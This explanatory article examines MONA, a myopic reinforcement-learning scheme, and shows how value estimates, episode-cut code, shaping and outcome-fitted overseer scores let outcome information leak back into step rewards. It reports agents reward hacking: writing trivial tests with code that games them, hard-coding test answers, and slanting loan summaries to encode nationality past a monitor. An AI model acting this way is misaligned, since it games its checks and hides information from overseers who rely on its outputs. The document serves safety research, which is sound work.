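# How outcome information leaks into step-level rewards through value estimates and overseer access

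## Step-level rewards and the three ways outcomes can re-enter them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having a reward function or a judge assign a numerical reward to its behaviour, then making highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train agents, which are language models that write code, browse the web or operate other software over many actions. The reward usually depends on how the whole attempt ended. Some safety researchers have proposed that an overseer instead score each action as it happens, and that training ignore whatever happens later. The agent then gains nothing by setting up a trick early in a task to raise its reward at the end. But this only works if the overseer's scores carry no information about how the attempt turned out, and such information can get into them in several ways, some hard to notice.

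### Returns and value functions

An agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action the agent could take in its current situation, or state. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model itself and the state is roughly the text in its context. A step is one action by the agent, and it ends with a reward or with a response from the environment that the agent could react to. Steps can be long. For example, an agent that writes ten software tests in a single reply has taken one step.

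Each step i has a reward, written r with the subscript i. The return from that step adds up the current reward and all later ones:

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. Later rewards count in full when γ = 1 and not at all when γ = 0. A value function V gives the expected return from any state if a particular policy continues the task from there. In practice, a second learned model often estimates V.

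Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. At each step it therefore favours the action for which

$$r_i + \gamma\, V(s_{i+1})$$

is largest on average, where the second term covers everything that the next state makes possible. This is where the planning comes from. An action that earns nothing by itself still gets credit for the rewards it leads to.

In many tasks, nearly all the credit has to be passed back from later steps in this way. *SLEA-RL* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, describes a common case in which the reward is zero at every step but the last, where it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The return from step t is then the final reward multiplied by γ once for each step still to go. With γ near 1, every step of a successful attempt receives almost the same credit, including the useless ones. Working out which steps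 contributed to the success is the problem of credit assignment, and it gives developers a reason unrelated to safety to want a separate reward for each step.

### Myopic optimization with approval from an overseer

Planning through rewards becomes a problem when the rewards are imperfect. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use "reward hacking" in its usual sense, for behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. They worry about hacks that the overseer cannot spot. An agent that optimizes over a long horizon can find sequences of actions that no human understands, and a high score on such a sequence might mean that the plan is brilliant or that the scoring is faulty.

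Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), has two parts. The first is to train each step only on its own reward, as if γ were 0. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, states the general rule that myopic training makes no updates from outcomes beyond a limited time horizon, and acknowledges that this reduces performance. For example, if only the finished product earns a reward, a purely myopic agent would have no reason to do the preparatory work well.

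The second part makes up for that. An overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task and adds this estimate to the reward. At state s, training then favours the action a that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward from the environment and the second is the overseer's approval. No later reward appears anywhere in the expression. (In practice one score may cover both terms, and Farquhar and colleagues do not separate them in their own language-model experiments.)

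*MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah that accompanies the paper, distinguishes two ways an agent can come to take account of the future. In "foresight-via-optimization", training carries later rewards back to earlier actions. In "foresight-via-reward", whoever assigns the reward thinks ahead and gives more reward to actions that look useful. MONA keeps only foresight-via-reward, so the agent learns long plans to the extent that the overseer can see the point of each step. The agent can still do better than the overseer would have done alone, because people can often recognize a good move they would not have thought of.

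All of this depends on the overseer's approval not being based on direct observation of the action's consequences. The overseer may use almost any method to forecast them. Farquhar and colleagues mention hand-written rules, human ratings, learned reward models, AI judges that follow written principles, and even research projects into what an action would lead to. The agent may argue for its action before the overseer scores it, though this gives it more room to oversell. The post also rules out step rewards that somebody has "reverse-engineered from outcomes". If a step's score goes up whenever the attempt ends well, the later reward is back in the objective, and the agent again has a reason to arrange endings that score well.

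How much dependence is too much remains unsettled. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint that reruns one of the original experiments, treats this as the critical open question about the method.

### A coding agent that writes its own tests

The running example simplifies a task from the MONA paper, in which a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The task imitates a situation where the developers have no trustworthy measure of success and rely on the agent to help supply one. In the paper's version, another language model grades the tests for validity and correctness but isn't told to grade how much of the problem they cover. The agent can exploit this by writing a test whose input is an empty list and whose expected answer is zero, and then writing code that always returns zero, as David Lindner,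 a co-author of the paper, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan.

The numbers below are invented for an agent that chooses between thorough and trivial tests at the first step and then writes code that suits its choice.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: overseer's approval of the tests | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Step 2: share of its own tests that the code passes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
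| Full return, γ = 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Held-out test score, which the agent cannot touch | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Under myopic training, the agent learns to choose thorough tests at the first step because they earn 0.6, while trivial tests earn 0.5. At the second step, it earns reward for passing whatever tests are there. Under training on the full return, the agent learns to choose trivial tests because they earn 1.5 in total, while thorough tests earn 1.3, although the resulting code gets half the held-out score. Mild discounting would not change this, because trivial tests have the higher return (0.5 + 1.0γ against 0.6 + 0.7γ) whenever γ exceeds one third.

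MONA allows anyone to run the tests. The pass rate is the immediate reward for the second step and a legitimate part of that step's training signal. The condition on approval only prevents the pass rate from changing the first step's score.

The example depends on the gap of 0.1 in approval, and Filan asked Lindner why there should be a gap at all. If the overseer checked only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and myopic training would not favour either. Lindner agreed, and expected the model's initial habits to decide which it wrote. He thought the grader in the experiments had probably favoured more comprehensive tests a little without being told to, much as a human reviewer would find ten near-identical tests odd. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA therefore depends on the overseer finding preparation for a hack at least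 slightly less appealing than honest work, even without knowing what the preparation is for. That seems reasonable to expect in many tasks, but it is an assumption, and a small change in the reward could reverse a gap of 0.1.

The table also shows why developers might be tempted to loosen the scheme. The myopic agent earns 1.3 against the ordinary agent's 1.5 on the only reward available in training. Farquhar and colleagues accept this gap as true almost by definition, since ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the total observed reward and MONA does not. When that reward is accurate, the myopic agent does perform worse. They doubt that MONA could have produced "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be excellent.

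### Hacks that fit inside a single step

The trivial tests are part of a multi-step reward hack, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy over several steps that achieves a high return, where at least two of the steps are jointly necessary for that return and neither is sufficient alone. Here, the two steps are writing trivial tests and writing lazy code that exploits them, and either one earns little without the other.

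A single-step hack is one undesired action that gets a high reward by itself, and MONA does not prevent it. In the example, the agent could write thorough tests and then, at the second step, write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer from a list. That would raise its second-step reward from 0.7 to 1.0 without solving the problem. Because the whole gain falls within one step, myopic training reinforces it like any other improvement. This sometimes happened in the original experiments, but a penalty on long programs kept it from increasing the overall reward. Flattery is another single-step hack, since a chatbot can earn its reward in one reply by telling a user what the user already believes. The agent can exploit the approval score in a similar way, because it still has a strong incentive to make its tests look better to the overseer than they are.

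Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA still helps because single-step hacks are easier to catch and usually do less harm than multi-step ones. An agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer with one action than over many steps, when it can tamper with the means of evaluation or move into situations that no human has seen before. Designers can also make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Farquhar and colleagues aptly call this argument pragmatic. It weakens as agents get better at doing damage in one step, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* grants that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback. MONA removes the incentive that training would otherwise give for multi-step hacks, provided outcome information does not leak into the approval, but it does not guarantee that such hacks never occur. An agent might stumble on one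 whose every step happens to look good, or might pursue one for reasons it did not learn from these rewards.

### Three routes back in

A leak is any route by which a step's outcome changes that step's training signal in a scheme that is supposed to exclude outcomes. There are three leaks to consider.

- A training algorithm cuts the return short after a step or a few steps and then adds a value estimate for the rest, which it has learned from how earlier attempts ended.
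- The overseer sees test results or the final state before scoring the step.
- Developers fit the approval model to data on which past steps led to success, so that outcomes shape its scores even when it sees nothing of how the current attempt ends.

Even a partial leak through any of these routes can give trivial tests the higher score. If the leak adds a fraction of the second-step reward to the first step's score, the arithmetic is the same as for the discount, and this happens once the fraction exceeds one third.

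In each case the reward still arrives step by step, which makes the leak easy to miss. The training loop receives one reward for the tests and another for the code, and it discards later rewards, as designed. A reward of 0.6 for the tests looks the same whether the overseer chose it by reading them or by looking up what happened afterwards.

People who want better credit assignment have good reasons to build step rewards from outcomes, and this common practice makes the confusion more likely. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes several current methods that do so. A survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), groups under one heading a method in which a language model judges each turn and a method that derives turn rewards from sparse final outcomes. *TRACE* (2026) bases its credit for each turn on the change in estimated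 value across that turn, and trains on this credit together with the reward for the final answer. This is appropriate for TRACE, which aims at better credit assignment and openly optimizes the outcome as well. However, if a developer kept its turn-level credits, dropped the outcome reward and set the horizon to one step, the result would look a lot like MONA but lack its protection.

The term "process supervision" is also ambiguous. Lindner told Filan that some people once used it to mean exactly what MONA does, while today it typically means rewarding each step and still optimizing the sum. Whether feedback comes at each step, whether training carries later rewards backwards, and whether the overseer's score already reflects the outcome are separate questions, and a scheme can get the first two right but fail on the third.

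When a leak pushes the coding agent towards trivial tests, its total observed reward rises from 1.3 to 1.5, so the training curves appear to show progress. Only the held-out score reveals the failure, by falling from 0.8 to 0.4, and nobody has such a score for most of the tasks MONA is meant for.

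## What the algebra shows about value estimates in short returns

Outcome information can leak through value estimates even when the overseer does everything right. A developer can collect an honest approval score for every step, train on what looks like a one-step reward, and still end up with ordinary reinforcement learning, because the usual formula for a short return ends with an estimate of all later rewards.

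That estimate is used because the total reward after an action depends on many later actions and on chance. The total varies widely between attempts, so an agent needs many attempts to learn from it. A learned value function, or critic, gives a steadier signal. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) recommends value functions because they let an algorithm judge an action before its delayed reward arrives. This is a problem in a scheme that is supposed to ignore the delayed reward, because the estimate carries information about that reward.

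### The n-step return

The n-step return from step t counts n observed rewards and then adds the value of the state that follows them:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

Replacing the remaining rewards with a value estimate is called bootstrapping. With n = 1, the return consists of only the current reward and the estimated value of the next state.

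Suppose that V is exact for the agent's current policy. Then V at the state after n steps equals, by definition, the expected discounted sum of all rewards from there on. Substituting that sum for V gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_t^{(n)} \mid s_t, a_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t, a_t\big] \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1$$

The right-hand side is the full return, which does not depend on n. Changing n therefore moves future reward between the observed rewards and V without changing how much of it the sum includes. A one-step return with an exact critic has the same horizon as the full return.

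In the running example, the agent finishes the first step with either thorough or trivial tests in its context. An exact critic values these states at 0.7 and 1.0, the rewards still to come. The one-step return is therefore 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 for thorough tests and 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 for trivial ones. Training favours trivial tests, although the overseer preferred thorough ones and never saw a test result.

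A developer might add only a fraction b of the next state's value, perhaps to supplement a weak approval signal. As with the discount, the choice flips once b exceeds one third. In general, the threshold is the gap in approval divided by the gap in value, here 0.1 divided by 0.3. If there is also a discount γ, the choice flips once the product of b and γ exceeds the threshold.

The threshold of one third comes from the invented numbers, and realistic settings can make it much smaller. In their coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the test-writing reward a weight of 0.1 relative to the code-writing reward. In the example, that weight would shrink the approval gap to 0.01 and leave the value gap at 0.3, so the threshold would fall to just over 3%. The weight doesn't affect purely myopic training, which never trades one step's reward against another's. Longer tasks also lower the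 threshold. If the agent wrote its tests once and then wrote five functions against them, each with the same gain of 0.3, the value gap would be 1.5 and the unweighted threshold would be one fifteenth.

The critic doesn't need to be exact either. Early in training it may give both states the same value, say 0.85. The one-step returns are then 1.45 for thorough tests and 1.35 for trivial ones, so the overseer's preference still determines the choice. As the critic learns to tell the states apart, the gap between its estimates grows towards the true difference of 0.3, and the choice flips to trivial tests once the gap passes 0.1. A leaky scheme can therefore look myopic at first and stop being myopic later, so a short trial run that produces thorough tests is weak evidence that nothing leaks. Under ordinary reinforcement learning in the coding task, Farquhar and colleagues saw somewhat narrower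 tests after 300 to 400 training steps and strong reward hacking only after about 500.

### Baselines and bootstraps

A myopic scheme can still have a critic. Many algorithms subtract the value of the current state from the return, which is harmless, unlike adding the value of the next state.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \times (\text{training signal for step } t)$$

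averaged over the actions that the policy samples. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. Now subtract from the signal some number c(s) that depends on the current state but not on the action. Its average contribution is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; c(s) = c(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

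because the probabilities always add up to 1. A number used this way is a baseline. Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the baseline can be any function of the states and actions up to the current state, as long as it leaves out the current action.

The result holds even for a baseline that a developer has fitted to final outcomes. If the critic values the start of the coding task at 1.4, the average full return of an agent that picks each kind of test half the time, the myopic signals become 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8 for thorough tests and 0.5 − 1.4 = −0.9 for trivial ones. The difference between them is still 0.1. Both signals are negative, so each update makes the sampled action less likely, but the push against trivial tests is stronger, so thorough tests become more likely on average. Large negative signals for every action do make individual updates erratic.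 A baseline of 0.55, the average first-step reward, would give signals of +0.05 and −0.05 and much less noisy updates.

The value of the next state depends on the action, because the action determines which state comes next, so this value doesn't average out.

So the presence of a critic in a training run tells an outsider little about whether the run leaks. Farquhar and colleagues trained a value-estimating language model alongside the policy in their own coding experiment, which is compatible with MONA if its estimates serve only as a baseline. (The cancellation is exact for the plain policy gradient. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a widely used algorithm that clips large updates, satisfies it only approximately, because the sign of the signal affects which updates it clips.)

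### Generalized advantage estimation

In many implementations the same formula contains a baseline and a bootstrap, which makes the two easy to confuse. PPO implementations commonly use generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced. An advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The method starts from the one-step residual

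$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

in which the last term is a baseline and the middle term a bootstrap. It then adds up the residuals of later steps with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the full observed return minus the baseline. At λ = 0, only the first residual remains, so the formula contains a single reward. A developer who wants myopic training might reasonably set λ to 0.

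Lowering λ would not make the agent myopic. Schulman and colleagues designed λ to trade noise against dependence on the critic while keeping the same long-run objective. In their analysis, bias means a departure from the policy gradient for the total reward. Lowering λ introduces bias only if the value function is inaccurate, whereas lowering γ introduces it however accurate the value function is. MONA requires this departure, so γ is the parameter to change.

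The signals below are for the first step, and assume an agent that currently picks each kind of test half the time and an exact critic for each setting of γ.

| Setting | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, λ = 1 | 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1 | 1.5 − 1.4 = +0.1 |
| γ = 1, λ = 0 | 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.1 | 0.5 + 1.0 − 1.4 = +0.1 |
| γ = 0, any λ | 0.6 − 0.55 = +0.05 | 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 |

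Schulman and colleagues also split the advantage by delay, using a response function that measures how much an action changes the expected reward a given number of steps later, compared with the policy's average. Choosing thorough tests changes the immediate reward by +0.05 and the next step's reward by −0.15, which sum to the full advantage of −0.1. A myopic signal should include only the +0.05, but the signal at λ = 0 still includes both changes.

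### How one-step updates carry a reward backwards

In one-step bootstrapping, each update uses only one reward and the critic's value estimate for the next state. Because the critic keeps what it has learned between updates, repeated updates still carry information about later rewards back to earlier actions.

For example, a task might have three steps, with a reward of 1 for the last step and 0 for the others. The critic starts with a value of 0 for every state. On each pass through the data, it sets each state's value to the reward for the step taken there plus the next state's value from before the pass, without discounting.

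| | State before step 1 | State before step 2 | State before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pass 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the second pass, the one-step signal for the first action is 0 + 1 = 1. An action that sets up the final reward therefore gets full credit for it, even though each update spans only one step. Real critics move only part of the way towards each new target, so credit still spreads back to earlier actions, but more slowly.

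One published implementation of MONA uses this same kind of update safely because it limits the number of passes. For Camera Dropbox, a small grid world in which the agent can block a camera to collect extra reward, Farquhar and colleagues set all values to zero, perform exactly M updates and then let the agent choose the best action. One update gives MONA, and as many updates as there are steps in an episode give ordinary reinforcement learning. The number of updates sets the horizon because the values start at zero and the updating stops. Neither condition holds in a typical neural-network training run, where the critic persists from batch to batch and may go through thousands of updates.

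Making episodes shorter doesn't solve this. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2018) describes an agent on a small grid with two goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 for each move, and episodes that end after three steps. The agent's value table did not include the time left, so one-step updates spread the value of the goals to squares too far away to reach them in time. The agent learned to head for the nearest goal even when it could not get there before the episode ended. Pardo and colleagues call this a leakage of values and point out that methods that use complete observed returns don't have this problem. A myopic scheme with a horizon of several steps has the same weakness if its critic has no information about how many steps remain before the cut.

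### A critic that has seen only approvals

The critic is not necessarily safe even if it never learns from test results or final rewards. The problem can remain when a developer trains it only on approval scores that the overseer gave before any consequences occurred, and bootstraps from those scores.

But the agent can influence later approvals too. Suppose instead that nobody runs the tests, and the second step earns only the overseer's approval of the code, which the overseer reads next to the tests. Short code beside ten trivial tests looks finished and gets 0.9, while longer code beside thorough tests raises doubts and gets 0.6. The critic learns these two values, so with bootstrapping the first step is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for thorough tests and 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for trivial ones. Training therefore favours trivial tests again.

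Every score in this version is foresight approval, and no outcome in the everyday sense enters the training data. But the second approval still comes after the first step, and the agent can arrange it. Farquhar and colleagues list hacks that target high future approvals among those that MONA is meant to discourage. A critic trained on approvals restores the incentive for these hacks. Using a horizon longer than one step for approval scores also restores it, but only within that horizon, which was four steps in some of Heath's runs.

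Adding up approvals also counts the same prospect of success repeatedly. An overseer may give a high score at each step because the task seems nearly done. If training sums those scores, an agent can get more total reward by staying close to the finish than by finishing. This can happen even if the overseer's forecasts are perfectly accurate.

### Where an episode ends

The code that handles the end of an episode is the most likely place to introduce a bootstrap by accident. An episode terminates when the task is over and no further reward is possible, as when a robot falls or an agent submits its final answer. It is truncated when the training code stops recording although the task could go on, usually because of a time limit. Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, reports termination and truncation as separate flags.

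Pardo and colleagues explain why the difference matters in ordinary training. After a termination the remaining value is zero, so the target is just the last reward. After a truncation there would have been more to gain, and if the agent's real task has no time limit, the target should include the value of the last state:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including time limits} \end{cases}$$

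They made the matching change to generalized advantage estimation in PPO. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. When they instead treated a limit of 300 steps as part of the task and told the robot how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end and fall over, because nothing after the limit counted.

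The robot that falls over is optimizing within its horizon, as a myopic agent should. Pardo and colleagues wanted a horizon far longer than a single training episode, like that of the robot that hops for two hours, but MONA has to avoid one that long.

MONA's cut after each step is technically a truncation, because the coding task continues after the tests are written. But training has to treat it as a termination, because nothing after the cut may count. A programmer who accurately labels the cut a truncation may therefore bring the estimated value of all later steps back into the return.

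This can happen by default. *on policy algorithm*, a file of training code derived from the Stable-Baselines3 library, adds γ times the critic's value for the final state to the stored reward when an episode stops because of a time limit. If a developer made every step a separate episode that hits its time limit, the stored reward would rise from 0.6 to 1.3 for thorough tests and from 0.5 to 1.5 for trivial ones. The critic would then learn from those inflated rewards, so in a longer task each state's value would come to include the value of the next, as in the three-step chain.

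The same file does two other things that can cause mistakes. First, after collecting a full batch, it uses the critic's value for the state after the last step to complete any unfinished episode. Second, it computes all advantages before it runs the hook that lets a developer modify the batch. Code that uses this hook to split the batch into single steps has to recompute the advantages, or training will use the old ones, which bootstrap across every cut. It also has to remove any value that the time-limit rule has already added to a reward.

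The published descriptions of MONA only partly cover how it deals with this. For their neural-network experiments, Farquhar and colleagues collect complete attempts, split them into single-step episodes, add the approval to the reward and then run regular policy gradient updates. Their PPO runs in Camera Dropbox use Stable-Baselines3. Heath keeps the released code's mechanism for repacking attempts into short episodes, along with its setting of γ = 1.0. At that setting, discounting provides no protection, so any protection depends on how the code treats the cut between episodes. Neither paper specifies whether the code marks the cut as a termination. Heath's repository includes a test that rewards stay attached to the right time steps after repacking, but that test doesn't check how the cut is marked.

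The results suggest that the original cut works. Farquhar and colleagues started one set of PPO runs from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the behaviour in roughly as many steps as it needs to learn the task from scratch. If a value estimate had been carried across every cut, the first steps of the hack should have kept being rewarded. This is indirect evidence from one small environment, and we can infer little from it about what a new implementation in another library would do.

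### Shaping and heuristics

The algebra of bootstrapping also appears under other names, in methods that alter the reward itself. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

$$\tilde{r}(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential. Schulman and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that this shaping leaves the optimal policy the same when the agent maximizes the full discounted return. Each potential is added once and subtracted a step later, so over a whole episode everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. Shaping can therefore speed up learning without altering what the agent eventually learns.

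The guarantee fails for a myopic agent because its horizon ends before the next state's potential is subtracted back out. The effect of shaping then depends on what the potential contains. If it is the value function of the optimal policy, choosing the action with the highest one-step shaped reward is optimal over the full horizon. In the example, the best possible return from the start is 1.5, so the shaped reward is 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.2 for thorough tests and 0.5 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0 for trivial ones. Generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0 is the same calculation, with the critic as the potential.

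Farquhar and colleagues prove an equivalent theorem in an appendix. If the approval equals the value function of an optimal policy, then MONA finds an optimal policy, so they correctly conclude that in principle myopia need not reduce performance. But "optimal" here means optimal for the environment's reward. If that reward is flawed, the theorem also implies that a myopic agent trained on a sufficiently informed approval score will learn the best available hack.

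Value functions can still be used as approval. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues built the approval from the value function of a policy that was optimal for the *intended* reward, which pays for the first box in the hole and subtracts points for any further ones. The equivalent in the coding example would be to value the two states by their held-out scores, 0.8 and 0.4. Adding these to the first-step approval gives 1.4 for thorough tests and 0.9 for trivial ones, so the value estimate now reinforces the overseer's preference. The designers of the experiment could do this because they knew the correct reward. Developers who have to learn the potential from the observed reward get values of 0.7 and 1.0 instead. Their reward is also reverse-engineered from outcomes, a kind that Farquhar and colleagues exclude in their post.

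Suppose foresight approval is used as shaping, with the overseer's scores of 0.6 for thorough tests and 0.5 for trivial tests acting as potentials. The second step then subtracts whatever the first step received. Over both steps, thorough tests earn 0.6 + (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.7 and trivial tests earn 0.5 + (1.0 − 0.5) = 1.0. The overseer's scores cancel out, so approval in this form affects what the agent finally learns only if the horizon is short.

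*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, turns the length of the horizon into an explicit dial. Their method adds a heuristic h, a guess at the value of each state, and shortens the horizon to match:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-m)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde{\gamma} = m\,\gamma$$

At m = 0, each step becomes a separate decision based only on the immediate reward and the heuristic. This has the same form as MONA, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Cheng and colleagues want faster learning, so they treat the pull towards the heuristic as a bias and raise m during training until the agent optimizes the original long-term return. In MONA, by contrast, m would stay at 0 permanently, because the method is meant to pull the agent towards the overseer's judgement.

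The example shows both ways such a scheme can fail. If the heuristic is the exact value function, the totals are 1.3 and 1.5 for every m (with γ = 1), so the agent learns the hack even with no horizon. If the heuristic gives both states the same value, the agent writes thorough tests while m is small and switches to trivial ones when m exceeds one third. A training schedule that gradually raises m would pass that point without any visible change in the rewards or the overseer's scores.

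### Implementation choices that close the leak

For a horizon of one step, the complete training signal should be

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t) - c(s_t)$$

where the baseline c depends only on what was there before the action. In a standard library, that comes down to a few choices.

- Set γ to 0 in the advantage calculation. Then λ no longer matters, because every later term has a weight of zero.
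- If γ has to stay above 0, split the data into single-step episodes and mark every cut as a termination, even though the task continues.
- Switch off the rule that adds a value at time limits, and recompute returns and advantages after splitting the data.
- Fit the baseline to each step's own reward and approval. This makes it less noisy than a baseline fitted to full returns. It also limits the damage if someone later bootstraps from it by mistake, since it can then let in only one further step.
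- Keep the critic's network separate from the policy's if the critic learns from outcomes for any other purpose. When they share layers, fitting the critic also changes the policy.

For horizons longer than one step, Farquhar and colleagues propose adding up the immediate rewards for a fixed number of steps, then adding the overseer's approval at the end of that window. This has the same form as an n-step return, with the overseer's judgement in place of V, and it excludes rewards beyond the window as long as that judgement doesn't depend on them. A critic used inside the window should take the number of steps remaining as an input, and its value at the end of the window should be zero apart from the approval. Farquhar and colleagues warn that steps within the window still interact in ways that are hard to predict, because later rewards shape how the agent will act at later steps, which affects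 what earlier steps earn.

All these choices affect only what the training code adds to the overseer's score. They don't change a score that already contains outcome information, for example because developers fitted the approval model to past results.

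## Training experiments in which approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when the overseer's score contains outcome information. In a task about loan applications, they kept the training myopic and changed only the source of the approval, and the hack that MONA had prevented came back. In their grid world, Camera Dropbox, the approval was also an estimate of future reward, yet the agent behaved as intended, so this result looks like a counterexample.

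### The loan task

In Loan Applications, a language model agent first summarizes a written loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only its summary. The designers don't want the applicant's nationality to affect the decision, so a monitor rates each summary from 0 to 10 for how strongly it discusses or hints at nationality, and the agent loses a tenth of a point for each point of the rating. At the second step, the agent earns 1 point for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. The agent and the monitor are both Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, but training changes only the agent.

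The designers deliberately biased the data that define correct decisions. For each invented applicant, they drew an income at random and set the expenses to that income plus noise. They labelled the applicant "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it. On the second step, an agent that decides by cash flow alone earns an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that decides by nationality earns 1.

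Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but MONA trained the summary only on the monitor's rating. Over five runs of each method, MONA agents earned a reward of roughly 0.4, the most they could earn without using nationality. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned well above that. The monitor rarely penalized either kind of agent, and the average penalty stayed below 0.002.

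A score above 0.4 implies that nationality is somehow affecting the agent's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues also tested this directly by swapping the nationality in each application and leaving everything else unchanged, including the correct answer. An agent that ignores nationality should score the same after the swap, while one that relies on it completely should fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, and the MONA agents' reward barely changed.

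The ordinary agents passed the information on through tone. In one pair of applications, a teacher earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The agent described a "very low debt-to-income ratio" in its summary of the Welsh version, but warned in its summary of the English version that the same figures leave "very little disposable income". Sometimes the agent made a decent application sound doubtful by listing what was missing from it, such as a credit history. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the experiment, Farquhar says that even human reviewers find the slant hard to spot unless they read the two versions side by side.

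The pressure on the agent to slant its summaries seems to have come mainly from the decision reward rather than the monitor. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it and still encoded it in the tone of the summary. The team thinks the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

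### Approval from a frozen decision model

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they scored the summary. They gave each one to a separate decision model that training left unchanged, let that model accept or reject the applicant, and used the reward for its decision as the approval for the summary:

$$r^A(s_1,a_1) = r_2(s_2,a_2), \qquad a_2 \sim \pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid s_2)$$

In a rollout, a policy called the continuation policy plays the task from a given point to the end.

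A good summary should help a competent reader make a good decision, so this approval rewards useful summaries without anyone having to define usefulness. It also removes the incentive, present in ordinary training, for the agent to develop a private code that only it can read, because the agent's own second step doesn't affect the score for its first.

But the agent could still gain by influencing the frozen model, and quickly learned to do so. It encoded the applicant's nationality in the sentiment of the summary, which the frozen model responded to. The swap test confirmed that nationality was again causing the decisions. Training was myopic throughout, but this did not prevent the hack once the approval contained a decision that the summary could influence. The result therefore isolates the condition on approval better than any of the other experiments do.

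### Slanted summaries and private codes

The frozen-model result raises a question about the original hack. If a slanted summary can sway a model that nobody has trained to read it, perhaps ordinary reinforcement learning never needed the two steps to work together. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the agents' summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash at different points in training and measuring how much worse it did than the agent itself:

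$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

An advantage of zero means that the frozen model decides just as well from the agent's summaries as the agent does.

Under ordinary training, the advantage started low and rose gradually. Early on, the agent seems to have written slanted summaries that would influence almost any reader. Later it found wording that its own second step could decode better, though this wording made the frozen model's decisions somewhat worse. The hack therefore began with the summary alone and came to involve coordination between the two steps as training continued.

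MONA's advantage was about 50%, close to the final figure for ordinary training. Since MONA agents earned about 0.4, the frozen model must have earned about 0.2 from the same summaries. These summaries were neutral, and the agent had learned to make better decisions from them. A large advantage is therefore not evidence of hacking unless the swap test also shows an effect of nationality.

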